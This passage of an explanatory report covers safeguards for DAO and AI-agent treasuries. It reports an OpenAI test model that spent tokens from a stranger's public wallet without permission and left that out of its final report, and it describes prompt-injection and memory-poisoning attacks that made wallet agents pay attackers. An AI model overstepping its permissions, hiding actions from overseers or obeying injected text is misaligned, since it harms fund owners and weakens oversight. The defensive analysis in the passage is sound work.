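A simple program that decoded each payload could have picked out the one that moved money. It would have needed to alert members only to the transfer, because a member who had received 20 alerts about empty proposals would probably have ignored the next one. Even then, somebody would have had to gather enough votes to beat the attacker. When Blockworks asked Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko whether a council with a veto would have stopped an attack that nobody noticed, he said the council should be paid to pay attention.

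### The Tally fault: a correct decision, wrongly recorded

Software can record the wrong decision even when the voter understands the proposal. From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a fault on Tally's website turned votes against proposals into votes in favour. The website prepared each vote as a transaction for the voter to sign, so voters who clicked "against" relied on the same software to show them their choice and to put it in the transaction.

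The remedy is to check the transaction with a tool other than the one that prepared it. Looking up the recorded vote on the blockchain would also have exposed the fault, though too late for that vote. An AI agent that pays through another company's service has the same problem. The service's own confirmation that the payment is correct proves little, so a separate check should compare the recipient and amount in the transaction with what the organisation approved.

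### The checks, in order

**Decoding the payload** means turning the raw data into named actions with recipients and amounts. It depends on the programs involved having published code, which Ma and colleagues found for more than 99% of the addresses they examined. A payload that calls unpublished code should fail the check. Neodyme also advises suspicion of programs that are recently deployed or can be altered, and of anything a reviewer doesn't easily understand.

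**Simulating the effects.** Decoding a payload shows its instructions but may not reveal all their effects, such as an amount that depends on the market price at the time. Cai and colleagues built a system that copies the state of the blockchain just after a proposal appears. It then casts simulated votes on behalf of past voters, moves the clock past the waiting periods and records what the payload does. The system worked for 9,098 of 10,190 past proposals. It failed for the other 11%, and a reviewer should treat such a failure as a reason to hold the payment.

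The results should list changes in permissions as well as balances. If the payload for the software team's $50,000 grant also lets the team's wallet withdraw more later, the treasury's balance still falls by $50,000, as described, and only the list of permissions reveals the problem. A change in permissions can also put outsiders' money at risk. In July 2026 an attacker with about $600 of voting tokens passed what looked like a routine upgrade at BarnBridge, a financial service. According to Blockaid, the attacker gained control of a program that users had allowed to move their money years earlier, and took about $777,000 from roughly 50 wallets.

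**Each action's result should be compared with its description.** At Pepe Cash, a small DAO, the proposer described a transfer of about 4 trillion tokens to a named marketing wallet. Cai and colleagues found that the payload sent 12.6 trillion to a different wallet, which the attacker controlled. Catching this takes no judgement, because both the amount and the recipient differed from the description. The proposer had also closely copied a proposal that members had approved before, as the Tornado Cash attacker did. A proposal that resembles an approved one should therefore be checked as carefully as any other.

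A payment can be unsafe even when its payload matches its description. Dotcom recounts how Compound's voters approved an honest change that professionals had reviewed, but a small coding error let users claim about $70 million in tokens they weren't owed. Comparing the two catches concealment, but finding honest mistakes takes a separate review of whether the code works.

**A check should confirm that nothing can change after approval**, including the code and the order of the steps. In May 2024 the lending service Sonne Finance lost $20 million after approving several steps that were safe only when run together. Its software let anyone run them separately, and an attacker ran one without the protective step that was meant to accompany it. Approvals also need an expiry date. Neodyme describes how someone could make an approved payment fail, persuade members to approve a replacement and later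 collect both.

Circumstances can also change after a simulation, so it has to be repeated immediately before execution. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents that sign transactions, found that a clean simulation run before such a change could make a reviewer trust an attack more.

**Approval should require a second reader**, who starts from the payload and doesn't see the first reader's summary until both have finished. Otherwise both may approve an action because of the same misunderstanding. According to Neodyme, the developers of Solana's standard voting software introduced a role for trusted people, such as auditors, who sign to confirm that a proposal's description matches its transactions. The usual objection is expense. In 2023 Fortune quoted an advocate of auditing every proposal who conceded that it was costly, slowed down voting and wasn't yet industry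 practice.

### What an AI reader adds

Language models weaken that objection. Cai and colleagues' system uses one to compare the payload's actions with the proposal's description. Each check costs about 8 cents and takes about nine seconds, which is cheap and fast enough to check every proposal, including spam.

The same researchers ran the most direct test of how well this works. They gave models 144 proposals that people had already labelled, and compared two methods. In the first, the model judged whether the payload contained anything malicious or hidden. In the second, it had to find the words in the description that justified each action. In a stricter version, the words justifying a risky action, such as a transfer or a change of control, had to include a specific address, amount or named operation.

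The published percentages imply that 88 of the 144 proposals contained a mismatch and 56 did not, which gives these counts:

| Method | Mismatches flagged (of 88) | Matching proposals flagged (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check without AI | 86 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, one overall question | 41 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, action by action | 73 | 14 |
| GPT-5, action by action | 87 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, action by action, stricter rule | 88 | 23 |

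When asked the overall question, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flagged 47% of the mismatches and 46% of the matching proposals, which is about as useful as random guessing. Newer models weren't reliably better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught only 35% of mismatches with the overall question, but 86% when it checked each action separately. A high detection rate can also be misleading. GPT-5 missed just one mismatch, but only because it flagged 143 of the 144 proposals.

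The full system did better on a larger set of 3,864 past proposals, of which two experts had labelled 893 as mismatched. It caught 98.3% of these, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the matching proposals. If those rates held in a DAO with 100 proposals a year and one mismatch, people would have to examine about eight proposals. That is manageable, and Cai and colleagues recommend using the system to select proposals for human review. Most alarms would be about carelessness. When the researchers scanned 10,190 executed proposals, the system flagged 671, of which they confirmed 544 as mismatched and judged 69 of those to be malicious.

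Most of the people who wrote those past proposals weren't trying to fool an AI, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 84 harmful descriptions to get past the reviewer. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the attacking model knew only the general method, and about 30% when it had the exact instructions. These figures make the reviewer look more effective than it was, because the researchers also counted an attack as stopped if a simulated voter could see the risky recipient or amount. Adding rules learned from successful evasions didn't help. On new attacks by a fully informed attacker, the original reviewer stopped 77.8% and the version with extra rules stopped 66.7%.

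Prompt injection is a risk too, since the party under review writes the description. In a small test, at least one of four planted instructions changed an unprotected reviewer's verdict in 68% of cases. Marking off the description as data reduced this to 4%, which was a single case. A sensible precaution is to have the AI list the payload's effects before it sees the description, but some risk remains because proposers can also write comments in their code. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) tests models on services that move funds between blockchains, and checks whether comments sway the models' judgement.

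Other recent tests concern individual transactions. *DeepTx* (2025) reports high precision and recall for a system in which several language models judge a simulated transaction before the user signs, but it was tested on phishing data. *Proof-Gated Signing* is closer to the case of an agent that makes payments. In 120 scenarios, an AI judge prevented 58.3% of attacks, and giving it a simulation didn't improve that figure. Guards that use a mathematical solver to check a transaction's effects prevented 93.3%. These guards were the paper's own, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. The judge did catch large trades with no minimum on what the agent would receive in return, which the guards could not, but it also refused every harmless trade set up that way.

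None of these tests measures whether a treasury with an AI reader loses less money. They support letting the reader hold a payment for a person to examine, but the reader's approval shouldn't replace any of the other checks. An organisation can also test a reader on the kinds of payments it makes itself. Dotcom describes an exercise in which security specialists sent the team at Aave, a large lending service, a mix of genuine and decoy proposals to sort. The same exercise would work for an AI reader if the organisation scores the reader's explanations separately from its alarms, as *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* does. If the AI flags a theft for the wrong reason, the person who investigates may find no problem and let the payment through.

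## How AI agents with wallets have been manipulated

The checks on a payload are designed for cases where somebody else writes the request and the AI only reads it. An agent with its own wallet can start a payment itself, so an outsider only has to get the agent to pay and doesn't need to submit a proposal. Reporters have covered several such losses since late 2024. The sums are small compared with the thefts from DAOs, probably because the agents held so little.

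### Freysa: 481 refusals and one payment

Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a pool of cryptocurrency in a public game in November 2024. Its instructions were never to send the money, and players paid a fee for each message they wrote to persuade it to do so. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won the pool of $47,316.

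The winner misled the model into treating its payment function as a way to accept money, then offered a donation. The agent called the function and paid out the pool. The winner hadn't argued against the rule, which was still in the agent's instructions, but the model didn't apply it because it no longer recognised the action as sending money. The attack resembles a proposal whose description doesn't match its payload, except that here the attacker misled the party that executes the payment. A fixed program that blocked every outgoing transfer would have enforced the rule, but it would also have made the game impossible to win.

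The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a maximum of $4,500. By that formula, the 482nd message cost about $420 and players paid about $53,000 in total, which is more than the prize. The pool received 70% of the fees, or about $37,000, which is less than the prize, so it must also have held other money or gained from a rise in the price of ether. The winner still made a large profit, presumably because other people had paid for most of the failed attempts. The operators had set up the game to be won, so they had no loss to recover.

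### AIXBT and the Grok wallet: ways in around the model

AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether (roughly $100,000) on 18 March 2025 from a wallet it used to build model portfolios. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, as saying that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that an intruder had got into the bot's control panel. But the article also says that the bot paid after two malicious replies, and suggests that the attacker used social media posts to get it to pay.

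Both accounts could be partly true, since someone inside a control panel may be able to feed an agent text that it then acts on. A maintainer has a reason to prefer the version in which the agent was not at fault, but the repairs fit that version. The team paused the panel, changed servers and moved its keys, none of which would make a model harder to manipulate. If the maintainer is right, no test of the model's resistance to manipulation would have found the weakness.

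On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB, then worth about $174,000, from the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers public posts on X. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted on X, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr said that it holds no keys to these wallets, that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that a prompt injection had got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. Bankr's software carried out the instruction and sent the tokens to the attacker.

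According to accounts collected in CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok decoded an obscured message and posted the plain text, as it might for any user. The original post is gone and CryptoSlate could not inspect it, so this is a reconstruction. If it is right, the text became a payment order only when Bankr's software picked it up. A review of either program alone could easily have missed the problem, because it is harmless for a chatbot to decode text and normal for a payment service to obey the account holder. Once the two were connected, anyone who could influence what Grok wrote in public could spend from its wallet.

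The attacker also seems to have expanded the agent's powers first. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the wallet a membership token that activated its full transfer abilities, although CryptoSlate treats the token as only part of the explanation. Unlike attackers of DAOs, who buy power for themselves, this one apparently gave it to the victim. Operators should therefore make sure that an outsider cannot change an agent's permissions by sending it something.

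Bankr later confirmed that most of the funds had been returned, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*. As at Tornado Cash, the recovery depended on the people who took the funds giving them back.

### Payments that nobody tricked the agent into making

In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $441,000 by mistake. Its developer, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it a wallet with $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply, and it began giving small amounts to people who asked for help. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that one user asked for money to treat a sick uncle. The agent tried to send a little over $300 but sent its entire holding instead.

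The uncle may well have been invented, but a successful con would have cost only about $300. Pash traced the rest of the loss to a crash that ended the agent's session before it had saved its state. After the restart, the agent still had its notes and personality files, but no record of how many tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount for the gift, mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase, and sent them.

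The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, about one-eleventh of the loss on paper. The transfer was more than a thousand times as large as the agent intended. A simple program that compared the intended and actual amounts would have caught the error without having to judge the story about the uncle.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model spent tokens that belonged to someone else. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that OpenAI had asked it to get a trading app running on a test version of Ethereum, where tokens have little real value. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. When it couldn't get free test tokens, it searched 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (the words that unlock an account) were public, and paid the fees from one that had a balance. Its logs show that it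 considered whether it had permission, then decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value.

The model left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later in an audit of earlier runs. OpenAI has since added protections to keep models off the internet during similar tests and expanded its monitoring to all model activity. The sum was trivial, but the case shows that a common safeguard, limiting what an agent can spend from its own wallet, doesn't stop it from spending from someone else's.

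### What an outsider can reach, and why memory is the hard part

A language model decides whether to pay on the basis of the text it has been given, called its context. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, examine how outsiders can change that text. Their paper is the later version of *AI Agents in Cryptoland*, from March 2025. They write the context at time *t* as:

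*cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)*

Here *p* is what users ask, *d* is outside data such as web pages and prices, *k* is fixed background knowledge, and *h* is the stored history of earlier interactions. The model turns all four into a probability for each possible action, and the agent takes the most likely one. An outsider can put text into *p* by writing to the agent, into *d* by writing something the agent will look up, and into *h* by getting the agent to save something or by breaking into its database. Nothing in the formula shows which text has the owner's authority.

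The researchers tried this on an agent built with ElizaOS, which they connected to X and to a wallet. With a public reply, they got it to send them ether on a test network, and then real ether. The simple attack stopped working after they marked outside text as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

It didn't stop an attack through memory. ElizaOS kept one history for all users, sessions and platforms and fed it back to the model as context. The researchers planted text through Discord, which the agent didn't act on at the time but ElizaOS stored. When someone later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address instead.

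Text planted in an agent's memory can manipulate it later because the agent retrieves the text as if it were part of its own past. The agent also treats earlier payments as a sign that a similar new one is normal, so a false record of a past payment can make a fraudulent payment look normal. The request that triggers the loss can come from an honest user, so anyone who reviews only that conversation will find nothing wrong.

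To compare attacks through outside data with attacks through memory, Patlan and colleagues built 135 multi-step tasks, including transfers, trades and DAO votes, and ran 564 attacks on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested three versions of the instructions, which were ordinary instructions, a security warning, and an order to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. All three versions also marked retrieved text as data. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most capable of the four models, attacks through outside data fell to nearly zero, but attacks through memory still succeeded 55.1% of the time. Even the order to ask for confirmation often failed when the false memories were subtle, as in the tasks that included DAO votes.

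The 55.1% figure applies only once the false record is in memory, because the researchers put it there themselves. The risk to a real agent also depends on how easily an outsider can add one.

Training prevented more attacks than warnings in the instructions, which had stopped only around 30%. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about 5,200 examples, some of which contained false memories. Successful attacks fell from 103 to 2 out of 121, and the model completed more of its users' tasks while under attack. But the test used only one-step tasks and a fixed set of attacks, which nobody adapted to the retrained model.

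Patlan and colleagues also recommend isolating stored memory and checking its integrity. A treasury could do this by keeping a separate history for each user and a list of payees that the agent can read but not edit. They tested models that developers have long since replaced, but the weakness persists. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory as one of four attacks on AI agents that research teams reported within ten days in July 2026.

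### How often current models give in

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks to hijack 13 models in 41 simulated jobs. In most of the jobs, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, in which the attacker can't respond to the agent's answer.

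Newer models resist manipulation better. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attacks on an outside benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that GPT-5.6 was substantially more robust than earlier models in all its tests, while Anthropic found Sol about level with GPT 5.5. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI's comparisons include older models such as GPT-5.1. By September, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same outside benchmark.

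An agent that resists manipulation in one kind of work may not resist it in another. Attempts to manipulate Claude Mythos 5 without added safeguards succeeded 0.45% of the time in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% of the time in its web-browsing test. The attackers and scenarios also differed, so the type of work doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an organisation can learn little from a single figure in a system card about how its own agent will behave when it reads invoices or grant applications.

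In the browsing test, professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 situations, and 3.7% of the attempts succeeded against Opus 5 alone. None succeeded when Anthropic added two safeguards outside the model, a program that inspects what the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions.

All these rates also depend on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, found that a more capable automated attacker could reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The planted instructions asked for random, harmless actions, so the attacks tested models' ability to ignore outsiders separately from their ability to recognise danger. Treasuries need the first ability more, because a $50,000 transfer to a thief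 can look exactly like one to a software team.

### Why a low failure rate is not a safe one

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

*Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, an agent that faces 482 attempts, as Freysa did, has about a 62% chance (1 − 0.998⁴⁸²) of being manipulated at least once. That chance passes 50% at 347 attempts and 90% at 1,151. One of the 482 attempts against Freysa succeeded, which is also a rate of about 0.2%, though a single success is weak evidence about the underlying rate.

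None of the 1,290 attacks on the protected browsing agent succeeded. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 0.23%. At that rate, an attacker who made 482 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

Independence means that a failed attempt has no bearing on the next one's chances. The published figures show how far this is from the truth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report Anthropic's results for two older models, which can be set beside the July figures:

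| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Forecast if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't rank the models. The formula overstates the risk in every row, and by more as the number of attempts grows, probably because the average hides large differences between situations. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on computers with a graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Many more attempts in the other 13 might all have failed. In the weak scenario the success rate was about 7.5%, which gives an attacker a 98% chance of succeeding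 at least once in 50 attempts.

The formula therefore overestimates the risk to an average agent and underestimates the risk to an unusually vulnerable one, and an operator usually doesn't know which they have. Attackers who learn from their failures would also raise the success rate over time. In the public competition, though, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that learning made little difference overall.

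Attempts can be very cheap. The organisers of that competition offered $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents per attempt and $29 per success against the most robust model. The prizes don't reflect the value of the participants' time, but even if the real cost were a hundred times higher, a success would cost about $2,900, compared with about $30,000 net to buy the votes delegated to the agent in the invented DAO.

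Charging a fee per message makes attacks more expensive. The average cost of a success is the fee divided by *p*, so attacks become unprofitable when the fee exceeds *p* times the amount the agent can move. If *p* is 0.2% and the agent can pay out $50,000, the fee would have to exceed $100 per message, which few honest applicants would accept. Fees also work only if everything the agent reads comes through the paid channel. An attacker can avoid the fee by planting text on a web page that the agent later reads.

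Rate limits slow attackers down but don't stop them. At ten attempts a day, an attack that works 0.2% of the time has a 13% chance of succeeding at least once within a week and a more than 99.9% chance within a year. The delay helps only if someone notices the failed attempts and responds.

This makes lockouts the most promising of the three. Suppose the operator notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens is:

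*p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)*

With *p* at 0.2%, noticing one failure in ten reduces the attacker's overall chance of success to about 2%, however many attempts they make. Noticing one in a hundred leaves it at 17%. Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. An attacker who can open 30 accounts, each with a new 2% chance, still has about a 45% chance of succeeding. A lockout that freezes the agent's payments avoids this problem, but then anyone can stop the payroll by sending the agent obvious attacks.

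### A steered agent compared with a captured vote

Submitting a proposal in the invented DAO requires $100,000 worth of tokens, but anyone who can write where an agent reads can give it input. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting AI agents send cryptocurrency. Such an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Whether many agents would fail together matters a great deal once agents vote.

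A failed attempt to capture a vote publicly ties up the attacker's money for days, and it can draw opposition, as it did at Indexed Finance. A failed prompt injection can be over in seconds and may be recorded only in a log file. Successful injections can be just as hard to notice, since the winning attacks in the public competition mostly left no trace in the agent's answer to its user. The payment does appear on the blockchain, but only after it is too late to refuse it.

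The Grok incident most closely resembles the attacks on DAOs in what the software checks. A DAO's programs can check whether a proposal is valid but not whether the DAO's members want it. Bankr's software had the same limitation with Grok. The order came from the account that controlled the wallet, and nothing in Bankr's description of the incident suggests that anything checked whether Grok's owner wanted the payment.

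The comparison with DAOs' voting contracts fails because an agent can refuse a request. Freysa turned down 481 requests, whereas a voting contract would have executed the first one that met its rules. A model can detect that a payee is new or that a request makes no sense, which gives agents a layer of defence that voting contracts lack. The 2026 figures show that this ability is improving quickly.

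An agent's refusals are harder to predict than a contract's rules. An attacker could look up BonkDAO's quorum and expect it to be the same the next day. An agent may refuse a message once and accept it on another attempt, or after its operator changes the model. It can also pay when nobody has given a valid approval. Lobstar Wilde sent its whole holding to a stranger who had asked for about $300, which a voting contract that works as written would not have done.

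## Limiting what one approval can reach

Even an agent that rarely gives in to manipulation will eventually approve a bad payment, so the treasury also needs to limit what one approval can do. Two takeovers from the summer of 2026 show how much those limits matter.

### Token of Power and BarnBridge

Token of Power was a governance token on Ethereum with 16,384 tokens in existence. According to Blockaid, an attacker bought just over half of them, then created, passed and executed a proposal in a single transaction on 9 June. The proposal created 10 billion new tokens, about 610,000 times the existing supply, and gave them to the attacker. The attacker sold them into a trading pool, a shared fund that swaps one token for another, and took out 944.2 ether. Blockaid values this at $1.59 million, and The Defiant's *Attacker Mints 10 Billion TOP Tokens Through Governance Takeover* at $1.58 million.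 Whoever had supplied the pool's funds bore the loss, and the attacker didn't need to take anything from a treasury.

The BarnBridge theft, in which about $600 of voting tokens led to a loss of about $777,000, also harmed outsiders. BarnBridge had placed users' money with lending services. According to Revoke.cash's *BarnBridge Governance Attack* (2026), it wound down in 2023, but its programs stayed on the blockchain. Users had given those programs allowances, which are standing permissions to move tokens out of their wallets, and the allowances still worked three years later.

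BlockSec's *~$1.35M Lost* (2026) reports that BarnBridge's voters could still choose which program controlled those allowances. Few people had tokens locked for voting by then, so the attacker's small stake carried 43% of the voting power, enough to meet the 40% quorum. Nobody voted against the attacker's proposal. After it executed on 15 July, the attacker took the money from some 50 wallets in about 12 minutes. By BlockSec's account, the proposal had been public for a week, with two days before voting, three days of voting and a two-day wait before execution. That wait contradicts Blockaid, which lists the lack of such a delay among the failures in every incident that summer.

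These losses were far from proportional to the price of the votes. BonkDAO's attacker spent about 7,000 times as much on votes as BarnBridge's attacker, but took only about 26 times as much. BarnBridge's loss depended on how much money users had left within reach of the vote. If voters had been unable to replace the controlling program, the attacker could not have used the same $600 of votes to take money from anyone's wallet. BlockSec advises projects that close down to give up such powers, for example through a final vote. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest that active DAOs, too, could limit what votes can change and how much any one proposal can spend.

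The same reasoning applies when an AI agent gives the approval, because the possible loss depends on what its key can do.

### Powers to separate, and powers to withhold

An agent that proposes a payment shouldn't also be able to approve and send it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, builds a similar split into AgentCore payments, a service through which agents pay for data and other online services. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* describes one role that sets budgets and another that pays, and neither can do both. AWS intends the budget role for fixed code or for code with a person in the loop. It warns that a role with both powers could bypass its limit by opening a new session with a larger budget.

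AWS's access controls enforce this split regardless of what the agent has read. If the split exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent still has credentials that can send the money, and one successful prompt injection is enough to make it do so. Giving the two roles to two agents adds limited protection, because a planted instruction in an invoice could fool both, especially if they run on the same model. At least one role should belong to a person or to a program that doesn't interpret text.

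An agent whose job is to make payments shouldn't be able to upgrade programs, create tokens or change permissions. A spending cap doesn't limit these actions because none of them is a payment. Creating 10 billion tokens, for example, didn't reduce any balance that a cap would have measured.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a common way to withhold these powers. The agent receives a session key, a limited key that the owner can revoke, and a fixed program in the wallet checks every request. That program can restrict which functions the agent calls, where it sends money, how much it spends and how often it acts. Listing what the agent may do is safer than listing what it may not, since a list of prohibitions would miss any function that a later upgrade adds. Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, the rule system for its programmable wallets, works this way. It applies the first rule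 that matches a request and rejects any request that matches none. Changing the rules requires a separate permission on the operator's key.

A written order never to call a dangerous function is much weaker, as Freysa's payout showed.

These systems do not fully check some kinds of signature. For users' wallets on Coinbase, a rule can allow or refuse the signing of a hash (a short code computed from other data), but it cannot inspect the data behind the hash. *Proof-Gated Signing* does not cover signatures that grant a spending permission without a transaction. An organisation should refuse both kinds unless the agent's job requires them.

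### Payee lists, caps and expiry dates

Most agents that pay bills deal with few suppliers, so their wallets can block payments to anyone else. Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, lets owners of its agent wallets list permitted recipients and rejects all other transfers. A list kept in the agent's memory gives less protection, because an attacker could plant text that alters it.

*Proof-Gated Signing* tested a fixed list of permitted programs, functions and recipients. The list stopped 71% of 140 harmful scenarios but also refused 17% of 120 honest ones. All 40 attacks it missed went through permitted programs, after an attacker changed a price or a fee between the check and the transaction. The percentages may not carry over to other treasuries, but the pattern makes sense because this kind of list limits where a transaction can go and doesn't check its price or fees.

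It is also easy to restrict which programs an agent calls or how much it spends without restricting who gets the money. Circle explains that its list of permitted programs checks which program the agent calls, but not who gains an allowance through that call. If the list includes a token's own program, the agent can grant anyone an allowance unless a separate rule restricts recipients. Safe, which provides multisig wallets, says in *Set up and use spending limits* that its limits "do not restrict who the spender sends to". An agent with a daily limit could therefore be manipulated into sending a thief the full amount every day.

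Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* describes how an organisation can let an AI agent manage funds while limiting how much it spends. An add-on program on the blockchain enforces the limit, only the multisig's signers can change it, and any larger payment needs the usual signatures. The guide's closing text gives the agent's daily limit as 10 USDC, but its sample code sets 1 USDC, which shows why someone should read the limit back from the wallet after setting it.

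Other systems enforce caps at different points. The Sui blockchain's own code applies rate limits, lifetime caps and expiry dates. Circle applies caps on its own service, and they cover only requests that go through it and only USDC and one euro-pegged token. A wallet owner who sets caps must set one per payment, per day, per week and per month, and an owner who sets none gets a default of 100 USDC a month. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes Coinbase wallets that have caps per transaction and per session and keep their keys in isolated hardware that the model cannot read.

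*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaving judgements, such as whether a supplier is suitable, to systems and people outside it. This seems right, since a simple program can check an amount against a cap but cannot judge a supplier.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft enforcement, in which the agent is told its remaining budget and relied on to comply, from hard enforcement, in which an outside monitor halts the agent. Soft enforcement can fail even without an attacker, because an agent that loses track of what it has spent cannot keep to a budget. The agent Lobstar Wilde lost track of its own holdings after a restart.

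Permissions also need an end date. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes sessions that expire after a set time, such as an hour, after which the service refuses further payments. A session's spending budget is optional, though, so a session that expires may still have no spending cap. AWS's command-line tool can also create sessions automatically. If a new session starts whenever the old one's budget runs out, the budget limits spending per session but not per day. Safe's add-on also supports expiry dates, according to Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module*. Telling an agent when its authority ends doesn't enforce the end date, because the agent's key still works afterward.

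Expiry dates might have prevented the BarnBridge theft. If users' allowances had lapsed after a year, the vote in July 2026 probably wouldn't have exposed any funds. Most agent wallets can't add limits to an allowance that has already been granted. Circle acknowledges that its policies don't cancel existing allowances, and that whoever holds one can use it outside Circle without any check. An organisation should cancel old allowances before it relies on a new cap.

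### The worst case for a $10 million treasury

Suppose an organisation with $10 million lets an AI agent pay up to $25,000 a day. Someone manipulates the agent, and people take two days to notice and stop it.

The result depends on when the cap resets. MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* describes a common design, in which the full allowance returns at the start of each period. If the theft starts just after a reset and ends just before the reset two days later, the agent can spend two allowances, or $50,000. If it runs from Monday afternoon to Wednesday afternoon, the agent can spend the allowances for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or $75,000. For any whole number of days:

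*Worst-case loss = daily cap × (days to notice and stop the agent + 1)*

The $75,000 is 0.75% of the treasury. Capping the total for the previous 24 hours, instead of the calendar day, would bring the loss back to about $50,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, uses such rolling totals. It also counts payments the agent has reserved but not yet completed, so the agent cannot exceed the cap by submitting several requests at once.

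These figures are the same however easily an outsider can manipulate the agent, but they depend heavily on how long it takes to stop the agent, including the time to change the wallet. With Safe's add-on, the agent keeps its old limit until the signers sign and execute the change. If a long weekend extends the two days to five, the worst case doubles to $150,000.

A thief who submits plausible invoices might go unnoticed for much longer. Over 90 days, a daily cap of $25,000 allows losses of up to $2.275 million. Adding a monthly cap of $150,000 would reduce that to $600,000, since 90 days can include parts of four calendar months. Organisations would still need the daily cap to contain a quick theft.

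### What breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that one cap covers everything that can leave the treasury. Small changes to the set-up can undo that:

| Set-up | Worst case over two days |
|---|---|
| One agent, $25,000 a day | $75,000 |
| One agent, $25,000 a day in each of three tokens | $225,000 |
| Eight agents, each with its own $25,000 cap | $600,000 |
| One agent that can also trade $2 million a day at any price | about $6 million |
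| One agent that can raise its own cap | $10 million |

The second and third cases are easy to create by accident. Safe sets its limits for each spender and each token, and the payment service FluxaPay sets its monthly cap for each agent, so each new agent adds another allowance. One malicious email could manipulate all eight agents. Zarpay's *Spending Limits* describes a way to avoid this, a single allowance that several named signers share.

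Several policies for one agent can also together permit more than anyone intended. Under *AESP*, an agent can do whatever any of its active policies permits. If it has a strict policy for daily business and a looser one for emergencies, it can use the looser one for daily business too, unless something outside the agent determines when an emergency has started.

Trades are harder to cap than payments. An agent that can trade with permitted partners at any price could lose nearly the full value of each trade, and a payee list would not stop it. Protos' *Inside DeFi 008* describes how a user swapped $50 million of dollar-pegged tokens for about $35,000 of another token in March 2026, through an established service and after accepting warnings about the price. An organisation might exempt trades from its payment cap because it expects to receive something of equal value, which would leave such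 losses uncapped.

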